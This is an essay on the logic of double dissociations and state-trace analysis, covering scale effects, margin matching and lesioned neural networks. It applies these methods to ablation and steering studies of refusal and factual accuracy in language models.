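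Neuropsychologists often require instead that each patient score within the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Davies points out that patients can meet this criterion without meeting DD2. Suppose the normal range starts at 80 on both tasks. Patient A scores 95 on Task I and 79 on Task II, and patient B scores 60 and 81. Each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other, but their Task II scores are only two points apart, which could be chance. A single resource could then explain both patients if B had lost more of it and Task II was insensitive to the difference.

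A researcher testing DD2 in a model can score the same prompts after each intervention, and so compare two responses to the same prompt on each behaviour.

### Two shared modules

DD2 rules out a single resource, but the tasks could still share all their parts. Davies describes a system in which both tasks use two modules, M1 and M2, but Task I makes heavier demands on M1 and Task II on M2.

Suppose, for example, that Task I needs 0.8 units from module M1 and 0.4 from M2, while Task II needs 0.4 from M1 and 0.8 from M2. An undamaged module supplies 1 unit. Each task's score is 100 times its smaller ratio of supply to need, capped at 100. If an intervention cuts M1 to 0.4, the score on Task I falls to 50 and Task II stays at 100. Cutting M2 to 0.4 has the opposite effect. The result is a perfect crossover, even though both tasks use both modules.

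Removing M1 altogether would reveal that both tasks depend on it, because both scores would fall to 0. If M1 served only Task I, Task II would be unharmed however badly M1 was damaged. A crossover from partial damage is therefore evidence that the tasks depend on at least two things in different proportions, but it does not show that either task has a part of its own. David Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that even a network with no separate modules can produce crossed deficits.

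### Ceilings and floors

On Task I in the table, the score stays at 100 while the resource falls from 1 to 0.5. This is a ceiling effect, in which the task is too easy for a loss of the resource to lower the score. In a floor effect, the score is already as low as possible, so further loss cannot lower it.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gives an example of very unequal task difficulty in GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters. In the copying task, the model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. It was right 99.5% of the time. In the addition task, it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20, and it was never right. No ablation can lower an accuracy of zero, so any attention head that mattered for copying would seem to matter only for copying.

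Huang therefore measured how far an ablation lowered the log-probability of the right answer, which can fall even when accuracy doesn't change. Ablating the five heads with the largest effect on copying, one at a time, lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 on new copying examples, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But the same ablations also lowered it by an average of about 0.27 on arithmetic. The difference between the tasks, 0.139, was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank to 0.056 in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). There is therefore little evidence that the heads are specific to copying, though they clearly matter for it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the selected heads did pass the specificity test.

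### When the scale changes the answer

Using log-probability doesn't fully resolve the problem, because it is only one of several possible scales. On the copying task, a fall of 0.412 in log-probability takes a typical probability from about 0.44 to 0.29. On arithmetic, a fall of 0.27 takes it from about 0.0006 to 0.0004, so the effect almost disappears when measured in probability.

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus described the general problem in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, so a dissociation is an interaction between intervention and task. Loftus imagined an experiment in which people's recall falls between 5 and 20 seconds after learning, and falls further in one condition than in the other. The larger drop does not necessarily mean that forgetting is faster in that condition. Loftus drew four curves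 that might relate the quality of a memory to the probability of recalling it, all of which fit the same recall scores. Forgetting was faster in that condition on two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions on another, and slower on the last.

Switching from percentages to log-odds can reverse an interaction in this way. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulated a mentoring programme meant to stop employees from quitting. It cut the rate of quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The effect was larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger for remote workers in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59). Rohrer and Arslan say that the right scale depends on the question,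 and they recommend reporting both. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at percentages, while log-odds would matter more to someone interested in the underlying dissatisfaction.

Avoiding extreme scores does not remove the problem. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) argue that ceilings and floors are just one form of it, and show that it also affects response times. In a standard model of how people make quick decisions, slowing from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a much larger drop in the quality of the evidence than slowing from 600 to 650. They endorse Loftus's conclusion that only crossover interactions survive every change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. A later extension, *Buy three but get only two*, states that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two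 experiment (one for each factor and one for their interaction) is always uninterpretable.

These rules need care when the two tasks are different behaviours. In the table of Tasks I and II, the average score is 80 after A and 15 after B, so the effect of intervention is 65 points. The task averages are 50 and 45, so the effect of task is 5. Task I scores 40 points higher than Task II after A and 30 points lower after B, and the interaction is half the difference between these gaps, or 35. Loftus would count this as a crossover, because the interaction is not the smallest effect and the order of the tasks reverses. But his argument assumes that one curve relates all four scores to the underlying quantity. Here each task has its own curve, and a single resource explains all four scores. DD2 is the safer requirement because it compares scores only within a task, so rescaling each task separately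 doesn't affect whether it holds. It requires the interaction to be larger than the effect of intervention, and the table doesn't meet it because 35 is less than 65.

There is some evidence that log-odds are the natural scale for steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath, and steered it towards or away from that personality. They modelled the result as

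log-odds of the behaviour = am + b + (evidence from the prompt)

where m is the steering strength, a its effect per unit and b the model's initial leaning. The model's predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for a simplified network, in which steering multiplies the probability of each token by an exponential factor before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

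If steering shifts the log-odds of a behaviour by a constant, its effect in percentage points depends on the behaviour's initial rate. A shift of −2 lowers a rate of 50% to 12%, but a rate of 99% only to 93%. If abstention started at 50% and refusal at 99%, steering could appear to suppress mainly abstention, even though it acted equally on both. Comparing the changes in log-odds would show the equal effect, but only at smaller steering strengths. Bigelow and colleagues found that the constant-shift rule failed at large strengths, and that steering had no clear effect in some models.

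### What can run short in a language model

Coherence may be one such resource in a language model. A refusal can be a stock phrase, whereas a correct answer usually needs a particular name or number. An intervention that makes all text less coherent could therefore destroy factual accuracy while leaving refusals intact. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) shows how easily steering can make text less coherent. About a quarter of the prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. Very strong steering nearly always shifted the model's preference between two answers, but the model's text often became incoherent or went off topic.

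*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) discusses a similar difficulty. Lesions made the models worse at predicting brain activity, but also far worse at predicting text. The paper recommends comparing lesions that remove different parameters but do equal damage to general language modelling.

The strength of a signal inside the model can also act as a resource. The further a refusal signal exceeds the threshold at which the model starts to refuse, the more of it an intervention can remove without stopping the refusal. *Refusal Steering* (2025) indicates that this distance can be estimated. In a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters, the component of the activation along a refusal vector correlated at up to 0.835 with a graded refusal score. A correlation of 0.835 accounts for about 70% of the variation between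 prompts, so the estimate is useful but imperfect.

A formula in *RAPTOR* (2026) gives the steering strength that a prompt needs. It relies on a classifier that reads some property from the activation and gives the prompt a log-odds score g(x). Steering along the classifier's own direction moves the score to a target g₀ when the strength is

α = (g₀ − g(x)) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the classifier's weight vector. Suppose ‖w‖ = 0.5 and the target is even odds, so that g₀ = 0. A prompt with a score of 6 needs a strength of −12, whereas one with a score of 1 needs only −2. Steering at −5 would push the second prompt past the threshold and leave the first on its original side, although both depend on the same signal. The classifier's threshold need not be the model's own, so one should check the prediction against what the model actually does.

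How well the model knows a fact matters in the same way. If the right answer is far more probable than any alternative, only a large disturbance will change the response. For an obscure fact, the right answer may be so slightly favored that almost any disturbance produces an error. A study that compared refusals of blatantly dangerous requests with answers about minor film characters would then find hallucination much easier to induce than compliance, whether or not the two shared a mechanism.

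### Matching prompts on their margins

The remedy is to compare prompts that are equally easy to tip. One first computes a margin for every prompt in the undisturbed model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a difference of logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

Here y⁺ is the response that shows the behaviour and y⁻ is the alternative. For refusal, these could be the openings of a refusal and a compliant answer. For a fact, they could be the right answer and the most probable wrong one. When each response is a single token, m(x) is the log-odds of y⁺ against y⁻.

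The researcher then pairs each harmful request with a factual question of similar margin, discards unmatched items, and applies every intervention to both members of each pair. The researcher should measure the change in margin as well as the change in response, because an intervention can shift the margin without changing the response. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the change in margin as the logit difference with steering minus the logit difference without it.

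Matching prompt sets on the overall rate of a behaviour is not enough, because sets with the same rate can respond differently to the same intervention. Suppose a model refuses half the prompts in each of two sets. In the first set, every prompt has a margin near 0, while in the second, half the margins are +5 and half are −5. Lowering every margin by 2 would nearly end refusal in the first set but, if the model always gives its most probable response, change nothing in the second.

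Matched pairs may consist of borderline requests and unusually well-known facts, so a result from them may not hold for typical prompts. The margins also need checking against complete responses, since a response that opens like a refusal may still go on to answer. Equal margins do not guarantee equal demands on every component, so matching cannot rule out two shared modules.

Steering may also violate the assumption behind DD2. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering raised the average logit difference but moved 29% to 43% of individual samples in the opposite direction, depending on the wording of the prompts used to build the vector. Suppose a vector lowers refusal but raises accuracy on a set of factual questions. Refusal would then be higher at a weak dose and accuracy higher at a strong one, which satisfies DD2 even though both interventions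 use the same vector. Researchers can guard against this by checking that each behaviour falls steadily as the strength increases. They can also use the same measurements in a state-trace plot, which tests more directly for a single underlying variable.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) came close to meeting these requirements on a large scale. The study tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Average accuracy was similar across the four areas, from 81% to 85%, so it had room to fall in each. For every task, the researchers found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most, replaced their activations, and measured accuracy on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on tasks in the same area and 2.5 points on tasks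 in other areas.

Han and colleagues made both comparisons. Removing the neurons for one area harmed its tasks more than other tasks (DD1). Performance on each area's tasks also fell more when its own neurons were removed than when another area's were (DD2). Neither a single resource nor a simple difference in difficulty can explain the averages. The areas may still share modules in unequal proportions, since removing a thousandth of the neurons is partial damage. Similar average accuracy also does not guarantee similar margins on individual questions, though DD2 does not require similar margins.

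### Matching interventions for severity

Two interventions can also differ in the total damage they do. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, a study modelled on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They lesioned five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer, in either the attention or the feedforward part. Another model then checked the responses for 21 symptoms adapted from a clinical test, such as unclear meaning, invented words and endless repetition.

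The two kinds of lesion did similar amounts of damage overall. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feedforward lesions and in 56.8% after attention lesions, with averages of 1.445 and 1.350 symptoms per response. To compare the pattern of symptoms, Roll and colleagues took the difference dₖ in the rate of each symptom between lesions of the same model, layer and severity, and combined the differences into one distance:

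distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₁²)

This came to 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 5.66. The largest single difference was in unclear meaning, which was 2.72 points more common after feedforward lesions.

The distance by itself does not rule out a resource artefact. The eight largest differences that Roll and colleagues list are all in symptoms that were more common after feedforward lesions, and these alone give a distance of 3.67. Hardly any symptom was more common after attention lesions, so the unmatched results contain no clear crossover. Feedforward lesions might just be slightly more severe, and some symptoms more sensitive to severity than others.

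The matched comparisons are therefore the important ones. Roll and colleagues paired each feedforward lesion with the attention lesion that produced the most similar number of symptoms, and the distance was 4.60. When they matched lesions by response length instead, it was 3.25. If a single resource governed every symptom, equally damaging lesions should have produced the same pattern. These results therefore count against a single resource, but not conclusively, because the pairs matched only approximately. Symptoms may also break the assumption that performance never improves as damage increases. After some feedforward lesions, a model wrote little except "the" over and over, which left it no opportunity to make subtler errors.

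Roll and colleagues also matched lesions in two of the models by how much each lesion changed the next-token prediction and the final-layer activation. Across 96 pairs matched on both measures, the median distance was 27.2 points. This is not directly comparable with 3.73, because it compares individual lesions, each tested on only 20 prompts, rather than averages over hundreds of lesions. Even two attention lesions could differ a good deal on so few prompts, so interpreting the 27.2 points would require the distance between attention lesions matched in the same way. Roll and colleagues caution that their controls do not perfectly match the two kinds of lesion for their effect on the model's functioning.

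The severity of a lesion also depends on the model. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a component from one layer caused no detectable symptoms, so a study limited to such lesions would have found no dissociation because performance stayed at ceiling. The contrast returned when Roll and colleagues lesioned several layers at once. With a quarter of the weights removed, damage to one feedforward matrix caused repetitive loops at a rate of 0.41, compared with 0.02 for one attention matrix. A comparison at one severity cannot show whether heavier damage to the attention matrix would have caused the same loops.

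## Using several intervention strengths to test for a single underlying variable

If researchers test each intervention at several strengths, they can check whether a single variable could have produced all the scores on both behaviours. They do not need to match strengths between interventions, and the result does not depend on the scale of either score.

### Reversed associations

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. It can produce a single dissociation if one task's performance-resource curve is flat over the range tested, and even a crossover if it helps one task and hinders the other.

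Suppose a single variable, caution, makes a model both refuse harmful requests and decline factual questions it could have answered. After a mild intervention, the model refuses 85% of harmful requests and answers 50% of the questions correctly. A stronger intervention leaves it with less caution, so it refuses only 60% but answers 58% correctly. These scores satisfy DD2 because reducing caution lowers refusal but raises accuracy.

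Dunn and Kirsner's remedy is to look for a reversed association, which they define as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, restate this as two required findings. Scores on the two tasks must change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair, which may share a condition with the first.

Suppose the undisturbed model refused 95% of requests and answered 62% of questions correctly. Both scores would then fall under the mild intervention. From the mild to the strong intervention, refusal falls further but accuracy rises. Caution alone cannot explain this, because if losing caution raised accuracy, the mild intervention should have raised it too.

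The general argument takes one line of calculus. If the scores t₁ and t₂ both depend on a single process p, then

dt₂/dt₁ = (dt₂/dp) / (dt₁/dp)

If each score always rises or always falls with p, neither derivative on the right changes sign, so the ratio doesn't either. The two scores must then always change in the same direction or always in opposite directions. Kadlec and van Rooij point out that when researchers can assume both scores rise with p, they can reject the single-process hypothesis if one score rises and the other falls between just one pair of conditions.

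### Plotting one behaviour against the other

The psychologist Donald Bamber introduced the state-trace plot in 1979. To make one for a language model, a researcher applies at least two interventions at several strengths each and measures both behaviours in every condition. Each condition is one point, with the score for one behaviour on the horizontal axis and the score for the other on the vertical axis. The researcher then checks whether a single curve that never falls can pass through all the points.

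Neither axis shows intervention strength, so 5 units of one steering vector need not be comparable to 5 units of another. Stretching or compressing an axis leaves the order of the points unchanged, so there is no need to choose between percentages and log-odds.

Suppose intervention X at three strengths and intervention Y at two strengths give these scores:

| Condition | Refusal of harmful requests | Factual accuracy | Sum |
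|---|---|---|---|
| X, weak | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Y, weak | 80 | 72 | 152 |
| X, medium | 70 | 65 | 135 |
| Y, strong | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| X, strong | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Both scores fall from each row to the next, so one rising curve fits all five points. X and Y could be different ways of lowering the same variable. Ashby and Bamber (2022) show in *State trace analysis* how to construct such a variable by adding the two scores. Both scores rise whenever the sum rises, so a model with one variable can reproduce the table exactly.

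Now suppose the weak dose of Y had given (80, 60) instead of (80, 72). Refusal would then be 10 points higher than under the medium dose of X, which gave (70, 65), but accuracy would be 5 points lower. This reversal is a crossover in the sense of DD2, so no single variable that raises both behaviours could fit the scores.

Testing several strengths gives a researcher more chances to find a reversed pair. If the experiment had included only the weak doses of X and Y, both scores would have been lower after Y, which could simply mean that Y was the more severe intervention.

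The spacing of the strengths also matters. If the weak dose of Y had been slightly stronger and given (68, 50), both its scores would be lower than those of X's medium dose and higher than those of Y's strong dose. A rising curve would fit again, even though Y still harms accuracy disproportionately. An additional dose of X that gave (65, 60) would reveal the difference. The two interventions should therefore produce overlapping ranges of scores, with several closely spaced strengths tested within the overlap.

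### Allowing for sampling error

A reversed pair can arise by chance. If each accuracy score came from 100 separate prompts, the difference between 60% and 65% would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the 5-point difference. With 1,000 prompts per condition, the standard error would be about 2 points. Using the same prompts in both conditions usually reduces it further.

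Testing every pair separately would produce too many false alarms, since five conditions already make ten pairs. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, instead tested the whole plot at once with conjoint monotonic regression. This method first finds the set of scores closest to the observed ones that puts the conditions in the same order on both behaviours. If all the scores in the example are equally precise, the smallest adjustment moves the accuracies of 60 and 65 to 62.5 each, giving a misfit of 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5. Moving the refusal scores of 80 and 70 to 75 instead would give a misfit of 50.

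The researcher then simulates many experiments in which the adjusted scores are the true ones and the only noise is sampling error, and fits each simulated experiment in the same way. The p-value is the proportion of simulations with a misfit at least as large as the real one. A small p-value counts against a single variable, but a large one may only mean that the experiment had too few conditions or too much noise. Stephens and colleagues note that their version of the test cannot measure evidence in favour of a single variable, although Bayesian versions can.

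Averaging can also create a false reversal. The results of an earlier category-learning experiment seemed to require two variables until researchers separated people who had learned the task well from those who had not. The proportion of good learners had acted as a second variable. Averaging across prompts could cause the same problem in a language model if one intervention slightly weakened every response while another ruined some responses and left the rest unchanged. Plotting groups of prompts separately would help reveal this.

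### Published dissociations under the stricter test

Stephens and colleagues applied the test to experiments that other psychologists had cited as key evidence for two separate processes. One set concerned the theory that people reason with both a fast, intuitive process and a slow, reflective one. In one of these experiments, people judged whether arguments were logically valid. Time pressure made validity affect their judgements less and the believability of the conclusion affect them more. Stephens and colleagues plotted how often people accepted each kind of argument with and without time pressure, and the four points lay very close to a single rising curve. One variable, such as how strong an argument seems, could therefore account for all four points, even though the effect of time pressure looks like a shift from one process to the other.

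Most of the reasoning papers did not report how much individual scores varied, so Stephens and colleagues ran their tests with several assumed standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 1, 6 of the 16 tests rejected a single variable when the standard deviation was 0.10, and none did when it was 0.20 or 0.30. Average standard deviations in the comparable studies they consulted ranged from 0.15 to 0.25, so the six rejections are doubtful.

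The other set compared two ways of learning categories. In some tasks, people could sort images by a simple rule, such as whether the bars in a pattern were wide or narrow. In others, they had to combine two properties in a way that is hard to put into words. The test rejected a single variable in only 10 of 63 datasets. At the usual 5% threshold, it would reject about three by chance even if one variable explained the results in every dataset.

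A single variable could also be rejected in only one of the 13 datasets where a manipulation was supposed to affect the two tasks differently, often in opposite directions. In that experiment, some participants were told that a partner's bonus, as well as their own, depended on their reaching a target score. This pressure improved performance on the tasks without a simple rule and impaired it on the tasks with one.

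Ashby, who helped develop the category-learning theory being challenged, and Bamber, who invented the method, dispute the interpretation of these results. They point out that almost all the category-learning studies tested for single dissociations, which are compatible with a curve that never falls. For example, if an intervention lowers refusal from 90 to 70 and leaves accuracy at 80, the two points lie on a horizontal line, which such a curve can include.

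Ashby and Bamber are right that the single dissociations have not disappeared. However, a single variable would also produce a horizontal stretch if one task were insensitive to it over that range. Stephens and colleagues have therefore weakened the case for inferring two processes from these dissociations, but they have not shown that there is only one. Some of the experiments also had as few as four conditions, which left little opportunity for a reversal to appear.

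### A trial on networks with a known structure

In *State-Trace Analysis*, Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) tried the method on small artificial neural networks that they had built themselves, so they knew the networks' structure. The networks learned to predict which of two stimuli would come next. The third stimulus in each group of three always matched the first in one task and always differed from it in the other. Yeates and colleagues plotted learning on one task against learning on the other at seven stages of training, for two sets of networks with different learning rates. The learning rate, which sets how much a network changes its connections after each error, was 0.15 in one set and 0.4 in the other.

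They expected all the points to lie on one curve, since faster learning should only move a network along it sooner. This held in a network with a single layer of adjustable connections, where one straight line explained 99.4% of the variation and accounting for the learning rate did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.3).

The other network had two layers of adjustable connections and a loop that fed its previous internal state back in as input. Its two learning rates produced separate curves. Adding the learning rate to the regression raised the explained variation from 94.6% to 98.1% (p = 0.001). The regression assumed straight lines, so it differs from a test for reversed pairs, but the curves also looked separate on the plot.

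Yeates and colleagues concluded that a second curve can reveal several processes within what most researchers would call a single system. Here, the learning rate had apparently changed the balance between learning in different parts of the network. They add that a single curve could result from several processes if a manipulation affects them all equally.

The amount of training and the learning rate varied in both networks. In the single-layer network, a higher learning rate had much the same effect as more training, so the two acted as one variable, but in the other network they did not. Similarly, adding one steering vector at two layers of a language model could produce two curves, because the layers in between process the change differently. The curves alone would therefore not establish that refusal and hallucination have separate mechanisms.

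### Counting parameters, not systems

Ashby and Bamber argue that the method counts how many parameters vary across the conditions, and that this number gives no information about how many systems there are. They illustrate this with a cannonball. An experimenter changes the angle of the barrel, the amount of powder and the weight of the ball, and records the ball's greatest height, its time in the air and the distance it travels. If air resistance is negligible, the ball's upward speed u and horizontal speed h as it leaves the barrel determine all three:

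height = u²/2g

time = 2u/g

distance = 2uh/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Two parameters vary, but people could reasonably disagree about the number of processes. One person might say that Newton's laws describe a single process. Another might count two, one that sets the ball's initial speed and one that sets its direction. A third might also count two, but mean vertical and horizontal motion.

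The equations also show that the result depends on which quantities are measured. Height and time both depend only on u, so plotting one against the other always gives a single curve, whatever the experimenter does to the cannon. Height and distance can vary separately because distance also depends on h. Similarly, two measures of refusal in a language model might lie on one curve while refusal and accuracy do not.

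Separate mechanisms can also produce a single curve. If X and Y both worked only by making the model's text less coherent, refusal and accuracy could lie on one curve even if refusal and accuracy shared nothing else. Ashby and Bamber prove a general version of this point. They define a single system as one in which any parameter change that affects one task also affects the other. Under this definition, a model with several systems can reproduce any plot that a single-system model produces. The reverse also holds, unless the plot contains an exactly horizontal or vertical stretch.

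Such a stretch would be evidence of separate systems, but distinguishing it from a slight slope would take a very large sample. The psychologist John Dunn, whom Yeates and colleagues cite, went further in 2003, arguing that one can infer that a manipulation affects a task but never that it has no effect.

With only two scores, researchers also cannot tell whether two parameters vary or more than two, because two parameters are enough to scatter the points over an area. Ashby and Bamber suggest measuring a third task. In a three-dimensional plot, one varying parameter produces a curve, two produce a surface, and three can fill a volume. In a steering experiment, the third score could be the model's ability to predict ordinary text, which would help show whether a loss of coherence accounts for the second parameter.

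### When strong doses reverse the effect

The test for reversed pairs assumes that each behaviour changes in only one direction as the underlying variable changes. Steering often violates this assumption at high strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that in a simplified network, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls as the strength increases, while a few tokens continue to gain probability and eventually dominate the output. The same pattern appeared in experiments on real language models.

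The probability that a whole response expresses the intended concept varies more predictably with steering strength. In the experiments, it mostly followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off, except at some strengths where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated. At extreme strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt, because each layer rescales its input to a standard size and a large enough steering vector makes the rest of the input negligible.

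Rescaling neurons can also produce reversals, as some of Gao and colleagues' curves show. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work on a different problem, in which steering towards a concept has the opposite effect. That work called such concepts "anti-steerable". If the effect is opposite at every strength, it is still monotonic and doesn't distort a state-trace plot. The plot becomes misleading when the direction of the effect changes with the strength.

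Suppose a steering vector applied at three increasing strengths gives refusal and accuracy scores of (90, 80), (70, 65) and (75, 40). Refusal falls and then rises slightly, perhaps because the model starts repeating stock phrases that the scorer counts as refusals. The last two points form a reversed pair, although both came from the same vector.

Kadlec and van Rooij give a mathematical example of how this can happen. They use it against Dunn and Kirsner's claim that a reversed association requires processes that vary independently of each other. Let one process have strength p and another −p², and let a task's score be their sum:

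t = p − p²

The score rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls, although p completely determines both processes. In steering, p could represent the intended effect and −p² the damage. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* finds that damage does grow roughly this way at low strengths. It measures damage by cross-entropy, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to the actual next token. Near zero, the increase in cross-entropy is proportional to the square of the strength, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage.

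A reversed pair at high strength may be real evidence of a second process, but that process may only be the text breaking down. Ashby and Bamber would also object to treating every such plot as evidence of two varying parameters, because a single parameter can produce a curve that rises and then falls. Bamber's original method allows for this because it tests whether the points lie on any single curve, monotonic or not. But distinguishing one bent curve from two separate curves takes many more points, since a researcher must show that untested conditions would not join the two.

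Restricting the range of strengths is usually easier. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* recommends searching only between zero and the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, which happens when a few tokens take most of the probability or the prompt no longer affects the output. Within that range, a researcher can also cap the increase in cross-entropy. No single maximum strength suits every experiment, because the effect of a given strength depends on the length of the vector, the layer and the model.

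For a state-trace plot, the range should end even earlier if either behaviour changes direction before the text degenerates. Researchers can find this point by plotting each behaviour against strength, separately for each intervention. They should use different prompts from those in the main test, because otherwise they could discard an inconvenient reversal by calling the intervention too strong. A token's probability also peaks at different strengths for different prompts, so an average may still be falling after some prompts have changed direction. If the remaining range contains too few overlapping points, researchers should add intermediate strengths, not stronger ones.

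## Double dissociations in networks without separate parts

A system with no part reserved for either behaviour can still produce a double dissociation that meets DD2 and a state-trace plot that requires more than one variable. Psychologists learned this by training artificial neural networks and then damaging them. Because they had designed the networks, they could compare the deficits with the networks' actual structure.

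### Reading concrete and abstract words

Some people with brain damage read concrete words such as "tent" better than abstract ones such as "rent", while others show the opposite. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes one patient, PW, who read 67% of concrete words correctly but only 13% of abstract ones, and another, CAV, who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. The scores cross over, so the loss of a single resource cannot explain both patterns.

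*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined opposite deficits of this kind in a network that has no separable components. The network, from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), was trained to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. Activity passes from 32 units for letters through 10 hidden units to 98 units for features of meaning, then through another 10 hidden units to 61 units for speech sounds. The meaning units also exchange signals with 10 "clean-up" units, and the sound units have a similar set. These loops let the network settle into a stable learned pattern, called an attractor, even if the initial activity only approximates it.

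Concrete words have more semantic features than abstract words in this network, and their features tend to occur together, so training gives them stronger attractors. When Plaut removed 20% of the connections from the letter units to the hidden units, the meaning units received a poorer approximation of each word's meaning. Performance fell more on abstract words because the clean-up loop was better at correcting the approximation for concrete words. When he removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, performance fell more on concrete words because the network had relied more on the loop for them.

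Every connection helps process both concrete and abstract words. One pathway supplies an approximate meaning and the other refines it, but neither is a module for one kind of word. The network is a trained version of the system described earlier, in which two tasks use the same two modules to different degrees.

Those were the usual results, but Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. Two copies of the network with damage to the same pathway could therefore form a double dissociation. Plaut concluded that the variation in effects among equally severe lesions raises doubts about relying on single patients.

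Malharin and colleagues then tried a simpler network, in which the letter units connect directly to 113 meaning units, which also connect to one another. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies showed the opposite. Damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases. The study therefore replicates Plaut's finding only for the connections from letters to meanings.

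The measure makes these deficits hard to judge. Malharin and colleagues calculated the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern of features, and they counted any difference between the two kinds of word, however small. Words with more features can also be further from their correct pattern. If damage silenced every meaning unit, the distance would be √16 = 4 for a word with 16 features and 2 for a word with 4. This may explain some of the deficits for concrete words, but it cannot explain why damage to the other connections usually harmed abstract words more.

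Opposite deficits can even come from turning a single setting up or down. Davies describes simulations by Christopher Kello and colleagues in which each hidden unit has the activation

activation = f(γ(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …))

where the a's are the activations of the units that feed into it, the w's are the connection weights, f is a nonlinear function and γ is a multiplier called the input gain. They trained the network with γ = 1 until it got every item right. With a lower γ it did better on new items that followed the rules than on exceptions, and with a higher γ it did better on exceptions. Gao and colleagues' scaling of neurons is a similar operation. If suppressing and amplifying the same neurons harmed different behaviours, this would be poor evidence of separate mechanisms.

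### Do larger networks behave differently?

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for dissociations in small networks and asked whether larger ones would show them too. In one experiment, a network with 16 hidden units had to copy a string of eight binary digits. If the first four digits were all the same, it also had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the main rule and 32 were exceptions. These were the strongest dissociations:

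| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| All weights rescaled equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The two hidden units form a crossover, and so do the two connections. Bullinaria and Chater attribute this to a few crucial units, which strongly influence the output but perform no identifiable function on their own. Rescaling all the weights equally never produced a double dissociation. It generally destroyed performance on the exceptions and spared the rule.

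Bullinaria later reported that the double dissociations dissolve into single ones as networks become larger and more distributed. To tell whether a network is distributed enough, he compares what each hidden unit contributes to an output unit with the total:

C = (contribution of one hidden unit) / (sum of all contributions)

If C is far below 1 for every hidden unit, removing any one unit hardly changes the output. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were much larger than the total, which is possible because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. With 100 hidden units, very few were larger than the total. Bullinaria finds that avoiding misleading results can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires.

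In a network of that size, damage reduces the total gradually. The network learns frequent and regular items first, and by the end of training their totals are furthest from the threshold for an error. These items therefore fail last, whether the researcher removes units or connections or shrinks all the weights. Because items fail in much the same order each time, the result is a single dissociation.

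Bullinaria doesn't regard Plaut's network as a counterexample. Like Plaut, he attributes its opposite deficits to the different demands that the two kinds of word make on the two pathways. He thinks the only disagreement is about whether to call the pathways "modules", and he suggests avoiding the word.

This explains the average results well, but not why damage to one pathway could produce either deficit. Crucial units may explain that, since Plaut's network had only 10 units in each hidden and clean-up layer. Malharin and colleagues' network may have the same weakness. Its words have at most four letters, so a meaning unit receives direct input from at most four active letter units, and losing one connection can have a large effect.

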